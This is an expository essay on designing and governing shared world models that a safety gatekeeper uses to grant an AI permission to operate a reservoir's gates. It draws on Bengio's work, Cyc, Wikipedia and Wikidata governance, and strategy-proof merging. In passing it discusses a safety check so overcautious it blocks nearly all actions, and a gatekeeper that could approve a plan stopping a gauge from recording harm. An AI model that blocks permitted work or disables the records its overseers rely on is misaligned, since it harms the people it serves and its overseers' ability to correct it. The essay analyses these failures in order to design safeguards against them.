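### Vetoes, inaction and a growing set

A single contributor can block every plan by giving high risk estimates. *Reliable Uncertain Evidence Modeling in Bayesian Networks by Credal Networks* (2018) points out that if one source gives an event a probability near 0 and another a probability near 1, the convex hull covers almost the whole range, even if all the other sources agree on one figure. At the reservoir, if one contributor puts the risk of every plan at 0.3, no plan passes, even if a thousand others put it at 0.001.

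Honest mistakes can have the same effect in a large group. If each new model has a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe plan, independently of the others, the plan has about a 5% chance of passing 300 models.

Bengio and colleagues saw this effect in simulations. An AI repeatedly chose among ten options with uncertain rewards, and a reward above a threshold counted as an explosion and ended the round. When the safety check retained many theories, it rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When it retained only the most plausible theories, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, because some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions.

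One remedy is to require evidence before a model enters or stays in the set. Reviewers might remove any model that gives the observed run of storms without an overflow a probability below 5%. At ten storms a year, a model with a risk of 0.3 per storm would be removed after nine quiet storms, or less than a year. C's model would be removed after 59, or about six years, and B's after 149, or about fifteen years. The rule therefore removes extremely pessimistic models much sooner than moderately pessimistic ones. But if C is right, there is almost a 5% chance of 59 quiet storms in a row, after which the reviewers would delete the correct model.

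A veto can also block the evidence that would overturn it. The estimates describe what happens when the AI operates alone, and nobody can observe that during a storm as long as the gatekeeper forbids it. Engineers would have to rely on component tests, or record what the AI would have done while a human moved the gates.

Some rival models make the same predictions until it is too late to prevent harm. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory in which "harm" means that harm has occurred with one in which it means that somebody has recorded harm. At the reservoir, the two theories agree as long as the gauge works. If reviewers drop the first theory because the data don't favour it, the gatekeeper may approve a plan that stops the gauge from recording an overflow.

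Plausibility weights are a less drastic remedy. Bengio and colleagues rank theories by their probability given the data and keep each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, the true theory stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence and a prior of 0.1, α has to be below 0.005. If a thousand theories start out equally plausible, α has to be below 0.00005, so the rule could drop only very implausible theories.

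Another drawback of weights is that additions no longer merge safely. Suppose A's, B's and C's models have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the cut-off α is 8%. All three stay, and C's model blocks a plan for unattended operation with the water half a metre lower. Then someone adds a model that is as plausible as A's and gives the same risks. C's share falls to about 6%, below the cut-off, so the rule drops C's model and the plan passes. The addition has given the AI a new permission, so a system with such a cut-off has to treat additions as decisions too.

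Models could also expire unless someone renews them. This would stop forgotten objections from blocking plans for decades, but it would also remove models without anyone deciding to at the time. If C retires and the warning about the sensor lapses, the AI may get permission even though the sensor hasn't changed. It seems safer for an expiry date to trigger a review and for the model to stay in force until the review is finished. Permissions can expire automatically, since that only reduces what the AI may do.

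Refusing a plan isn't always safe, though this all assumes it is. If the gatekeeper rejects every plan during a storm, the gates are still in some position, and the water keeps rising. ARIA's 2024 call therefore proposes backup controllers that can take over from an advanced AI and provably keep the system safe, starting from any state the AI might bring about within a short time.

Engineers would also have to check the backup controller against every retained model, and it may not pass. Suppose no operator can reach the dam, and the backup controller, which holds the gates half open, has a risk of 0.02 in all three models. The AI's worst-case risk is 0.05. Neither option meets the limit, so the gatekeeper needs a further rule, such as choosing the option with the lowest worst-case risk, here the backup controller, and raising an alarm. A cautious default can also waste water that farms need,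 and the gatekeeper won't take that harm into account if the specification limits only overflows.

### Separate contexts in Cyc

True-or-false statements that contradict each other can also be kept if they are divided into groups and the software reasons about each group separately. The longest experience with this comes from Cyc, a common-sense knowledge base that Doug Lenat's group began building in 1984. Lenat (1998) reports in *The Dimensions of Context-Space* that it became increasingly hard to fit every fact and rule into one consistent world. In 1989, when Cyc had more than 100,000 rules, the group divided it into hundreds of contexts. Cycorp's *Microtheory* defines such a context, or *microtheory*, as a group of assertions that share a set of assumptions.

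Two microtheories can contradict each other without causing an explosion. One could contain V and another "not V", and a program reasoning within either one would never combine the two. To use a statement elsewhere, the software has to *lift* it, which means importing it along with any assumptions the new context doesn't share. In Lenat's example, a cult believes that a UFO is hiding behind a comet. A newspaper could report only that if the cult's beliefs are right, a UFO is hiding behind the comet. Similarly, "the backup valve closes too late" would become "if B's reading of the valve test is right, the backup valve closes too late". A and C can accept that sentence, but the gatekeeper can't learn from it whether the valve closes in time.

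Lenat calls the first version of the system inadequate. Lifting took so much computation that the group allowed only trivial cases, so people gained little from writing out a context's assumptions and rarely did it. It was also hard to decide which context a statement belonged in. Lenat proposed describing contexts by twelve properties, such as time, place and level of detail, to make both lifting and placing statements easier. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) still lists contexts, with the ability to reason across them, among sixteen requirements for a trustworthy general AI.

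Some conclusions can't be drawn when their premises are in different contexts. Suppose a hydrologist's context contains "if debris blocks gate 1, the water will pass twelve metres", and an operator's context contains "debris is blocking gate 1". If the gatekeeper works in a third context and can't import both, it can't infer that the water will pass twelve metres, so it gets no warning. It should therefore require positive evidence that a plan is safe, and never count the absence of a warning as such evidence.

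Probabilities from different contexts are also hard to combine. Cano and colleagues show that an outcome can have a probability of 99% under one condition and 99% under another, yet be impossible when both conditions hold. For example, a valve might close in 99% of storms with ice and 99% of storms with debris, but always jam when a storm brings both. If nothing is known about the combination, Cano and colleagues allow a default of no strange interaction, but they class this as an additional assumption. In a world model, that assumption should have a named author and be open to challenge like any other.

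*Multi-context systems* make the connections explicit by linking knowledge bases through *bridge rules*, which add a statement to one context if certain statements hold in others. *Advancing Multi-Context Systems by Inconsistency Management* (2011) explains that these rules can leave the system with no consistent state. Suppose a permission context contains the constraint on S, and three bridge rules import R from a river context, V from a dam context and "not S" from an operator's context. Each context is consistent on its own, but the imports make the permission context contain R, V and "not S", which are again jointly inconsistent.

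*Preferential Multi-Context Systems* (2015) describes a *diagnosis* as a choice of bridge rules to switch off, or to apply unconditionally, so that the system becomes consistent again. Here, switching off any one of the three imports is enough. If R or V is switched off, the operator's objection stands and the gatekeeper refuses, but if "not S" is switched off, the AI may operate alone. Software should choose automatically only between the diagnoses that lead to a refusal.

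Alternatively, the gatekeeper could check a plan against every combination of contexts. This covers the case where B and C are both right, which neither of their separate models covers. But the number of combinations grows as quickly as the number of repairs of an inconsistent model, so modellers could do this only for the few disputes that affect the same permission.

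## How Wikipedia and Wikidata govern disputed edits

Whichever method a shared model uses, people still have to decide some disputes, such as whether to delete a rival model that blocks a plan. Volunteers have settled disputes between strangers on Wikipedia since 2001 and on its sister project, Wikidata, since 2012. The Wikimedia Foundation, an American non-profit, runs the servers for both but leaves most decisions about content to the volunteers. Wikidata is closer to a world model than Wikipedia is, because it consists of structured statements that software can query rather than prose.

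### A dispute on Wikipedia, step by step

Suppose the reservoir has a Wikipedia article. Expert A adds the sentence "The backup valve closes in time during storms", and expert B changes it to say the opposite. Wikipedia's dispute resolution page describes what they can do next:

1. *Revert.* A restores the earlier text. This is a normal way to object, but a "three-revert rule" limits how often one editor may do it on the same page within a day. Editors who keep reverting each other are *edit warring*.
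2. *Talk page.* A and B explain their objections on the article's discussion page. Almost every later step requires them to have done this, and arguing in the short notes that accompany edits doesn't count.
3. *Third opinion.* If only two editors disagree, they can ask an uninvolved editor for an informal view. Wikipedia's *Dispute resolution requests/Guide* recommends a separate noticeboard for complex disputes, where volunteers moderate the discussion.
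4. *Request for comment.* An editor puts a specific question to the whole community, and a bot notifies people who have signed up to take part.
5. *Closure.* An editor who took no part in the discussion reads it and writes a summary of what the participants agreed on.
6. *Arbitration.* An elected committee of experienced editors hears the case and issues a binding decision.

Administrators, who are volunteers with extra powers, can step in at any stage. They can block an editor or *protect* the page, which temporarily prevents some or all editors from changing it. Protection stops the edit war but leaves one of the two versions on display.

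When editors dispute a Wikipedia article's title, the existing title stays until the discussion ends. A similar rule would be risky for a world model. If the base version contains V (the valve closes in time) and B has just seen the valve fail, keeping the base version during the discussion would also keep the AI's permission in force. A safer rule would be to use whichever version permits the AI to do less until the discussion ends.

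The arbitration committee does not accept disputes about an article's content. It could ban B for insulting A, but it would not rule on whether the valve closes in time. This keeps a small group from dictating what articles say. But it also means no one has the final word on a disputed sentence, and a correct sentence can lose its only defender if that person is banned for bad behavior.

Wikipedia's content policies often let editors agree on a text without settling the facts. According to the Australian magazine Information Age, articles must be objective, rely on reliable and verifiable third-party sources, and contain no original research. Editors therefore have to determine only what reliable sources say about a valve's closing time, not whether the valve closes in time. If the manufacturer's report gives 80 seconds and an inspector's report gives 110, the article can mention both.

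This approach works less well for a gatekeeper, because a verifier can't calculate with a statement that sources differ. And if B timed the valve this morning, Wikipedia would exclude the result as original research until a reliable source had published it. In a world model, a new, properly recorded measurement should count immediately, at least if it is evidence against a permission.

### How often disputes end, and how

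Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia*, searched a copy of the English Wikipedia from January 2010 for edit wars. They ignored very short articles and those with fewer than 100 edits, which left about 223,000 of 3.2 million. They then looked for pairs of editors who had reverted each other, and gave each article a score:

M = E × (sum of the smaller of N₁ and N₂ over all such reverts)

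Here E is the number of editors involved in mutual reverts, and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of edits that the two editors in a reverting pair have made to the article. A pair with 300 and 120 edits adds 120 to the sum, while an experienced editor and a vandal with two edits add only 2. The sum leaves out the pair that fought most, so that a feud between two editors doesn't make an article count as controversial.

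About 12,000 articles, less than 1% of the encyclopedia, scored above 1,000, the threshold at which human judges generally agreed that an article was controversial. Fewer than 100 scored above a million. *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024) gives examples of the three patterns that Yasseri and colleagues found. The editors of "Bombing of Dresden" fought and then reached a consensus. "Japan" alternates between peace and conflict as new events occur. "Anarchism" has never had a peaceful period.

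The low share of controversial articles is encouraging, but the total includes many articles that hardly anyone edits. In a world model, disputes would probably concentrate on the claims that determine permissions. Agreement may not last, either. In 44 articles about solid facts and concepts, successive edit wars peaked about 1,300 edits apart on average. Yasseri and colleagues suggest that newcomers who dislike the settled text may start the next war. A world model should therefore link each settled claim to the discussion that settled it, so newcomers can see which arguments people have already considered.

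After reading talk pages, Yasseri and colleagues concluded that debates rarely end on their merits. Usually outsiders intervene, one side gets exhausted, or one group clearly outnumbers the other. This is a qualitative impression, but it fits their finding that in many articles, five pairs of editors accounted for more than half of the conflict score. If the more persistent side tends to win, the result is weak evidence about the valve. AI agents would make this worse because they don't get tired.

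Requests for comment are meant to help settle disputes, but many end without a resolution. Im (2018) published *rfc.sql*, a dataset of 7,316 requests from the English Wikipedia. MIT CSAIL's *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved* reports what Jane Im, Amy Zhang and two colleagues found in it. An uninvolved editor had formally closed about 57% of the discussions, and roughly another 10% had ended informally in clear agreement. The remaining third had no resolution. After 30 days, a bot removes the notice inviting comments, whether or not anyone has closed the discussion.

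The researchers also interviewed ten of the editors who most often close such discussions. Common causes of failure were unclear or biased opening questions, long quarrels that nobody wanted to read, and topics too obscure to attract outsiders. A dispute about one backup valve could easily be too obscure. One week into a discussion, a program could predict with 75% accuracy whether it would reach a resolution, using more than 60 features such as the discussion's length and the participants' experience. A safety team could use a similar program to find disputes that need more people.

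The one-third failure rate applies only to disputes that editors had already failed to settle on the talk page, but it would still be too high for a gatekeeper. Thirty days is also a long time to wait. If the reservoir has ten heavy storms a year at random times, the chance of at least one during a 30-day discussion is about 56%. The model needs rules for what the AI may do until the discussion closes and for what happens if nobody ever closes it.

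Disputes are difficult to count. *Contested Citations* (2025) studied disputes over scientific publications on Wikipedia, which resemble disputes in a world model more than political arguments do. In a first sample of 100 events flagged by software, only 33 were genuine disputes. Most of the others came from incomplete or incorrect records of who had added or removed a citation. After stricter checks, the dataset contained 2,221 disputes in 1,681 articles, involving 3,548 publications. A safety team that monitors disputes automatically would need similar checks against the actual text.

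Disagreement among editors can also be useful. *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2017) estimates editors' political leanings, on a scale from −1 to 1, from how much text they had added to articles about American conservatism and liberalism. It measures how polarised an article's editors were by the variance of their scores. Across more than 220,000 articles on politics, social issues and science, those with more polarised editors tended to be of higher quality. Polarised groups also had longer but less hostile discussions and cited Wikipedia's policies more often.

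For political articles, one additional unit of variance in editors' political leanings multiplied the odds of a higher quality grade by about 19. But a variance of 1 would require half the editors to be at each extreme. The variance among all editors of political articles was 0.04, and a difference of that size corresponds to odds only about 12% higher. The measure of political leanings was also rough, and it had a correlation of 0.35 with the party preferences that 28 editors stated in a survey.

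A machine-learning model graded the articles by features of their content, so the grades don't measure factual accuracy. The better articles may also have attracted a wider range of editors, rather than being better because of them. Still, the study gives some reason to include experts from rival schools when a group reviews a disputed assumption, provided they share rules for arguing about it.

### How Wikidata stores a disagreement

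Wikidata describes each thing, such as a city or a painting, by *statements* that consist of a property and a value. A property can have several values. Each can have *references*, which name its sources, *qualifiers*, which add details such as a date or a method of measurement, and a *rank*. Wikidata's *Help:Ranking* defines three ranks:

- *Preferred* is for the most current value, or the one that best represents the consensus.
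- *Normal* is the default and expresses no judgement.
- *Deprecated* is for errors and for things people once wrongly believed. Old values that were correct in their time keep their normal rank and get a date.

Deprecating a wrong value is better than deleting it because the next editor can see that it is wrong and won't add it again.

Suppose the backup valve has to close within 90 seconds, and its Wikidata item contains two values for its closing time in a storm.

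| Closing time in a storm | Reference | Qualifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 80 seconds | Manufacturer's report, which A and C rely on | Calculated, 2019 |
| 110 seconds | B's inspection report | Measured with a stopwatch, 2026; disputed by A |

Anyone who opens the item can now see both values, where they came from and who objects. But software usually reads Wikidata through queries, and the simplest kind returns only the *best-ranked* values, which are the preferred values if there are any and the normal ones otherwise. It doesn't return references or qualifiers, which require a longer query.

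| Rank of 80 seconds | Rank of 110 seconds | Result of a simple query | Does the valve close in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | normal | 80 and 110 | undecided |
| preferred | normal | 80 | yes |
| normal | preferred | 110 | no |
| preferred | preferred | 80 and 110 | undecided |
| normal | deprecated | 80 | yes |

If the verifier uses such a query, the rank determines the result of the merge. An editor who changes the rank of "80 seconds" from normal to preferred hides B's measurement from the verifier, even though nobody has deleted it or found anything wrong with it.

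*On assessing weaker logical status claims in Wikidata Cultural Heritage records*, by Di Pasquale, Pasqual and colleagues, describes how Wikidata handles two attributions for the painting *Madonna with the Blue Diadem*. The attribution to Gianfrancesco Penni has preferred rank and the one to Raphael has normal rank. A simple query therefore automatically returns only Penni, without any editor having to decide that the attribution to Raphael is wrong.

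Qualifiers can get lost too. Wikidata describes a painting by Giacomo Balla as part of a triptych, with the qualifier "possibly". The statement has the best rank, so a simple query returns it, but without the qualifier. A verifier could similarly receive "the valve possibly closes in time" as "the valve closes in time".

Under Wikidata's rules, a rank should express the consensus, not an editor's own view, and editors should discuss disputes on the item's discussion page. Anyone who objects to a value can add the qualifier "statement disputed by". According to the help page on statements, consensus also determines the value in a dispute, but editors can add other views as additional values if they have a source and suitable qualifiers.

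But the criteria for the preferred rank can conflict. If people have measured a river's length by different methods, *Help:Ranking* recommends preferring the result from the most commonly used or scientifically valid method. Manufacturers might usually calculate closing times, while timing them with a stopwatch in a real storm might be more reliable.

Many contributors don't use these features as intended. On Wikimedia Phabricator, where volunteers and developers discuss changes to the software, one experienced editor complains that most new users don't notice ranks, and that they add values with the wrong rank or delete values they should deprecate. That is one person's experience, but Di Pasquale and colleagues also found signs that editors record too few disagreements. Only 0.4% of visual artworks in Wikidata have a debated attribution, compared with 8.5% in the image database of RKD,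 a catalogue of Dutch art. The two collections contain different works, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the lack of a recorded dispute in a Wikidata item is weak evidence that experts agree.

A gatekeeper could avoid missing hidden values by retrieving every value that is not deprecated and using the least favourable one. Here it would use 110 seconds and keep a human at the gates, whichever value was preferred. Editors could then grant a permission only by deprecating the unfavourable value, so a second person should review any such deprecation. The rule also fits the earlier argument that software can automatically merge additional rival models but not deletions.

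### Constraints that warn without blocking

Wikidata's schema includes *property constraints*, such as "a person has only one date of birth". Wikidata describes them as "hints, not firm restrictions" (quoted in Peel 2022, *Constraint-a-thon*). If an editor enters a value that breaks a constraint, the software saves it and shows a warning, according to a task description on Wikimedia Phabricator. Constraints can be mandatory, normal or suggested, but the software doesn't enforce even the mandatory ones. It does enforce more basic checks, such as whether a value has the right data type, according to the developers' documentation (Wikimedia, *Constraints*). The schema-guided merge, by contrast, writes nothing until someone has settled every contended slot.

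*A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues, 2021) compared 311 weekly copies of the database to find out how well warnings work. It found 76.5 million statements that editors had permanently removed and 10 million, mostly in astronomy, that they had deprecated. It also checked five kinds of constraint. The table covers *type constraints*, which limit the kinds of thing that may have a property. For example, an occupation normally belongs to a person, an animal or a fictional character.

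| Level of constraint | Current statements that break it | Removed statements that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 0.08% | 33% |
| Normal | 0.76% | 15% |
| Suggested | 20% | 40% |

Statements that broke a constraint were much more common among the removed ones, which suggests that editors find and remove violations. But editors may have removed some of these statements for other reasons, and the study didn't count violations that editors had fixed or caused by adding statements. The 0.08% was still about 38,000 statements, and there were 3.6 million violations of normal type constraints. A verifier that relied on one of these statements could approve a dangerous plan before an editor fixed or removed the statement.

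Blocking every violation would cause other problems, because the constraint is sometimes wrong. Wikidata has a property "towards" for the direction of travel at a transport stop, and all 64 statements that used it broke its type constraint. Many of them used it to show which way blood flows in a vein. Shenoy and colleagues suggest extending the constraint to cover veins instead of correcting each statement.

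Even when a constraint is correct, software may be unable to determine which statement to change. If one person's entry lists a spouse but the spouse's entry doesn't list that person, either the spouse's entry is missing a statement or the first person's entry is wrong.

A few errors can cause a very large number of violations of constraints between classes. Two classes are *disjoint* if nothing can belong to both. In *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata*, Doğan and Patel-Schneider (2024) found about ten million violations of disjointness constraints and traced them to 14,480 "culprits", the most general classes that break a given constraint. For example, Wikidata classified "bow" as both a gun and a draft weapon, and the 26 narrower classes under "bow" inherited the error.

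More than 10,000 of the culprits arose because Wikidata used "gene" for both an abstract sequence of information and the physical molecule. The two meanings of "closed" at the reservoir are the same kind of problem. Doğan and Patel-Schneider conclude that reclassifying "gene" in Wikidata would resolve all of these culprits. In a large world model, tracing violations to common causes could likewise make the experts' work manageable. It would also help them find incorrect constraints, such as Wikidata's rule that nothing can be both a watercraft and an aircraft, which seaplanes violate.

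Wikidata can function with ten million contradictions because its own software draws no conclusions from them, but a verifier based on classical logic could prove any statement from a single contradiction. Wikidata's practice of warning about contradictions therefore suits drafts of a world model, where it lets people keep working, but not the version the gatekeeper uses.

Much of the disagreement on Wikidata seems to be about how to describe things. *Agreeing and Disagreeing in Collaborative Knowledge Graph Construction* (2023) found the most disagreement on three pages, where editors propose new properties, ask for properties to be deleted, or request comments on policies and practices. These pages deal with general questions, while each item has its own discussion page where editors can point out errors. The contributors to a world model may also spend a lot of time arguing about its schema,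 and they can't settle those arguments by testing a physical part such as a valve.

### How a small group captured Croatian Wikipedia

From at least 2011 until 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian-language Wikipedia. They introduced far-right bias and disinformation, and blocked or banned editors who objected or reverted their edits. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) gives the example of Jasenovac, a concentration camp that Croatia's fascist regime ran during the Second World War. Between 2017 and 2020, the Croatian article called it a "collection and labor camp", whereas the English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp.

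The Croatian article also gave denialists' much lower estimates of the number of victims the same weight as professional historians' estimates, which looks neutral on the surface because the article reports several sources. The rule that articles follow reliable sources therefore protects readers only if the people who judge reliability are honest and competent. The dispute process did not help much, because the administrators could block the people who tried to use it.

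The Wikimedia Foundation published an assessment in 2021 that described the case as "project capture". It partly blamed the existence of separate editions for the national variants of what many linguists consider one language. Kharazian and colleagues object that the Serbian and Bosnian editions were in the same position and don't seem to have suffered the same fate. They interviewed members of the Croatian and Serbian communities, as well as people with roles across Wikipedia, and propose that three features together made the capture possible:

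- The Croatian edition was a valuable target.
- In its early years, it was not very open to new administrators.
- Its members preferred informal, personal leadership to formal rules.

This explanation is plausible but not well tested, since it comes from comparing only two communities, but it is still worrying for world models. A model that grants permissions is a valuable target for anyone who wants to give an AI more freedom to act. Its first contributors will probably be a small team who know each other and see little need for formal rules. Croatian Wikipedia had 181 active editors in an average month, and a model of a single reservoir would have far fewer.

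Outside help came slowly. The Signpost (2021), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, quotes the assessment's conclusion that Wikimedia's global system of requests for comment had evidently failed and that there was no adequate alternative. By 2020, volunteers had removed many of the administrators and banned the worst offenders from Wikipedia.

Comparing the Croatian articles with other language editions made this capture obvious. Checking whether the articles were consistent with each other, or whether their statements had references, would not have detected it. A captured world model could look just as orderly, so it would help to compare its main assumptions with those of independently governed models. Contributors also need to be able to appeal to people outside the project who can suspend a permission immediately, without first requiring proof that the project's leaders are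 acting in bad faith.

### Rules for text written by AI

On 20 March 2026, the English Wikipedia's editors adopted a policy against using language models to write articles, by a vote of 40 to 2. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, reports about AI-written text had been overwhelming editors, and such text often broke the content policies. Adair (2026) explains in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that the previous guideline prohibited only generating new articles from scratch, while the new one also covers changes to existing articles.

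Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) lists two exceptions to the ban. Editors may use a language model to translate articles. They may also ask one for basic corrections to their own writing, if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026) cites an administrator who said that editors had agreed on the need for a rule, but earlier proposals failed because editors found the wording too vague or too rigid. According to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*, the German-language edition had already adopted a more comprehensive ban, with the support of almost two thirds of the participants.

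Simpler automation remains common on both projects. Wikipedia's bots do routine work, such as removing the notices from old requests for comment, and their operators generally need approval before running them. On Wikidata, bots also add large amounts of data.

Planners of shared world models can't copy the ban, because they expect AI assistants to write much of each model. But the distinction between improving someone's wording and adding new content would still be useful, and software could enforce it better in a formal model than in prose. If an AI assistant rewrites an axiom, a reasoner can often check whether the new version is logically equivalent to the original. Suppose the assistant shortens "the valve closes in 80 seconds in a dry test" to "the valve closes in 80 seconds". This drops the condition, so the two statements aren't equivalent, and the system would treat the shorter one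 as a new claim. A person would then have to take responsibility for it and supply evidence.

### From an encyclopedia to a permission

Wikipedia can publish first and correct later because most errors do limited harm before someone fixes them. Its dispute resolution page tells editors that "there are no deadlines" and advises them to take breaks from heated arguments. An error in a world model can lead the AI to open a gate within minutes, and correcting the model afterwards won't recover the water. Edits that could give the AI a new permission therefore need review before they take effect, as do deletions of rival models. B's warning should stay in force if B takes a break from the argument about the valve.

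Wikipedia also relies on its readers' judgement. A reader who sees that sources disagree about the valve can check the references, notice that one figure comes from the manufacturer, and decide to be careful. A verifier does none of this unless people have written it into the model as a rule. For example, they could require a measurement from the past year before V counts as true, and exclude any value with the qualifier "disputed by". The second rule should apply only to values that favour a permission. Otherwise A could remove B's measurement from the calculation by disputing it.

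Experts have no formal standing on Wikipedia. Yasseri and colleagues describe its editorial policy as favouring consensus over credentials. That makes sense for a site where most contributors use pseudonyms and anyone can check a published source. The operators of a world model can identify their contributors and test them with calibration questions. But letting specialists decide the claims in their own fields can produce a permission that every specialist opposes. It seems better to let one qualified valve engineer suspend V, but to require a passed test and a second engineer's agreement to restore it.

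Wikipedia's uninvolved closer would be worth copying, but with more authority. The closer reports what a discussion has agreed on and may find no agreement. For the few claims that determine permissions, somebody must have the authority to rule on the content itself, such as whether B's stopwatch measurement is good enough to use. That person should have no stake in the AI's operation and should publish the reasons for the ruling. If no ruling comes before the next storm, a human operator stays at the gates.

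## Dishonest, dependent and AI-written contributions

Most merging formulas assume that contributors report what they believe and make independent mistakes, which partly cancel out when there are many reports. But if someone wants the AI to run the gates, their false entries will all favour the same result, and that person can read everyone else's entries before choosing their own.

Calibration questions don't solve this, because they test skill, not honesty. A contractor who profits from unattended operation could answer every calibration question truthfully, earn a high weight, and then lie about the one probability that determines the permission. With equal weights, A can obtain the permission alone under the logarithmic pool but not under the linear pool, where the pooled probability stays above 0.023 whatever A enters.

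### Lying to a merging rule

A merging rule is *strategy-proof* if no contributor can ever get a merged model that suits them better by misreporting their beliefs. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2007), in *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging*, assume that the liar knows the rule and everyone else's reports, which is realistic for a model that all contributors can read. They measure how well the result suits a contributor in three ways:

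- *Weak*: the merged model is compatible with the contributor's beliefs.
- *Strong*: the merged model implies the contributor's beliefs.
- *Probabilistic*: the score is the share of the worlds allowed by the merged model that fit the contributor's beliefs.

Suppose a hydrologist reports only R (sensor reliable) and an engineer reports only V (valve closes in time). An operator who has watched many storms believes "not S" (not safe unattended) but doesn't know which device is at fault. The table shows the Hamming distance from each world to each report, first with the operator's honest report and then with a false report that both devices are inadequate.

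| R | V | S | Hydrologist | Engineer | Operator, honest | Sum | Operator, lying | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| true | false | false | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| false | true | false | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| false | false | false | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If the operator is honest, the top three worlds tie, so S stays open and the model records that at least one device is good enough. If the operator lies, the bottom three tie, so "not S" enters the model, as the operator wanted, and the model no longer rules out that both devices are inadequate.

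Everaere and colleagues worked out when such lies can succeed.

| Merging rule | When lying cannot help |
|---|---|
| Drastic distance, with sum or leximax | Always, on all three measures |
| Hamming distance with sum | If the liar's true beliefs leave nothing open; on the weak and strong measures, also if there are only two reports and no constraints |
| Hamming distance with leximax | Only on the strong measure, with two reports, no constraints, and a liar whose true beliefs leave nothing open |
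| Accepting only what follows from every repair | Always, on the weak and strong measures |

Leximax does badly because it is designed to satisfy everyone, so a small change in one report can change the whole result. Everaere and colleagues also proved that under distance-based rules, contributors never gain by pretending to know less than they do. With the sum, if any lie helps on the weak or strong measure, then some lie that claims too much knowledge also helps. Asking for evidence for each statement is therefore a good defence. The operator would then have had to show what was wrong with both devices.

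These results protect against people who want the model to agree with their beliefs, but not against people with a stake in whether the AI gets permission. Suppose B still privately thinks the valve closes too late but will earn a bonus if the AI runs the gates. If B enters A's verdicts, two of the three reports support the all-true world, and every distance-based rule in the table selects it, so the AI gets permission. B has lost by all three measures because the merged model contradicts B's beliefs, so the drastic distance still counts as strategy-proof.

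Voting has similar limits. A voting rule that selects one of three or more options, can select any of them, and never rewards lying must be a dictatorship (the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem). Dietrich and List (2007), in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, proved a similar theorem for votes on linked statements. They also found that voting on conclusions is less vulnerable to lying than voting on premises. For instance, if the experts vote only on S, B has no reason to lie about the sensor to block S.

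### Copies and duplicate identities

When a fourth expert agreed with A, merging by distance accepted S. If that expert copied A's entry, or is A using another account, then A's opinion was counted twice, and that decided the merge. Under the majority postulate that Konieczny and Pino Pérez describe, a view prevails if it is repeated often enough. The postulate sets no number of repetitions, and in the reservoir example one is enough.

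Counting identical reports only once would stop simple duplicates, but it would also discard real corroboration, such as two engineers who each timed the valve. What matters is how far the reports' errors depend on each other. Suppose *n* estimates each have an error variance of σ², and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. The sum of the errors then has a variance made up of *n* terms of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

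σ²/*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The average of *n* independent estimates, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/*n*. If each pair of estimates has errors with correlation ρ, the *n* estimates are only as informative as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. For example, if 40 engineers relied on some of the same tests and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they are as informative as 1.95 independent engineers. Adding more engineers could never raise this number above 1/ρ, which here is 2. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) calls such upper bounds "remarkably low". Yet most mathematical methods for combining experts' judgements assume independence, as *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts* (Wilson, 2017) points out.

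Software can look for copying by comparing mistakes, an approach from a field called *truth discovery*. Suppose two engineers are each wrong 10% of the time, and each quantity has ten equally likely wrong values. If they work independently, they will enter the same wrong value for 0.1% of quantities. If one copies the other, they will do so for 10%. Shared correct values are much weaker evidence of copying, because they rise only from 81% to 90%. The method works only for quantities whose true values people later learn, and a careful copier can change a few entries to avoid detection. It also can't easily distinguish copying from reliance on the same faulty test. If provenance records show that two entries cite the same test report, the software can count that report once.

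*Covariance intersection* is a more cautious method for combining two estimates when their correlation is unknown. It claims only as much precision as would be justified whatever the correlation is. For a single quantity, the result is never more precise than the better of the two estimates, so agreement between them does not increase confidence. *A Benchmark and Layered Evaluation Protocol for Evidence-Grounded Shared Belief Updating* (Bezerra and Yamazaki, 2026) cites both approaches as reasons to test whether robots that share observations treat redundant reports as independent confirmation.

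### What Byzantine fault tolerance guarantees

Ordinary CRDTs keep copies identical only if every copy follows the protocol. A copy that deviates, through malice or a bug, is called *Byzantine*. Suppose a dishonest contributor sends "V is true" to the gatekeeper's copy and "V is false" to an auditor's copy, and numbers both as edit 1. When the two copies compare vector clocks, the counters match, so the software exchanges no edits. The gatekeeper can then act on a claim that the auditor never sees.

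*Making CRDTs Byzantine Fault Tolerant* (Kleppmann, 2022) prevents this by identifying each edit by its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the edit's content. Finding two different edits with the same hash is practically impossible. Each edit also contains the hashes of the edits just before it, so if the latest hashes on two copies match, their whole histories match. If they differ, the software traces the histories back and exchanges the missing edits. In the example, both claims about V would reach both copies and the contradiction would be visible. Each copy checks whether an edit is well formed using only the earlier edits that it refers to, directly or indirectly, so every copy gets the same result.

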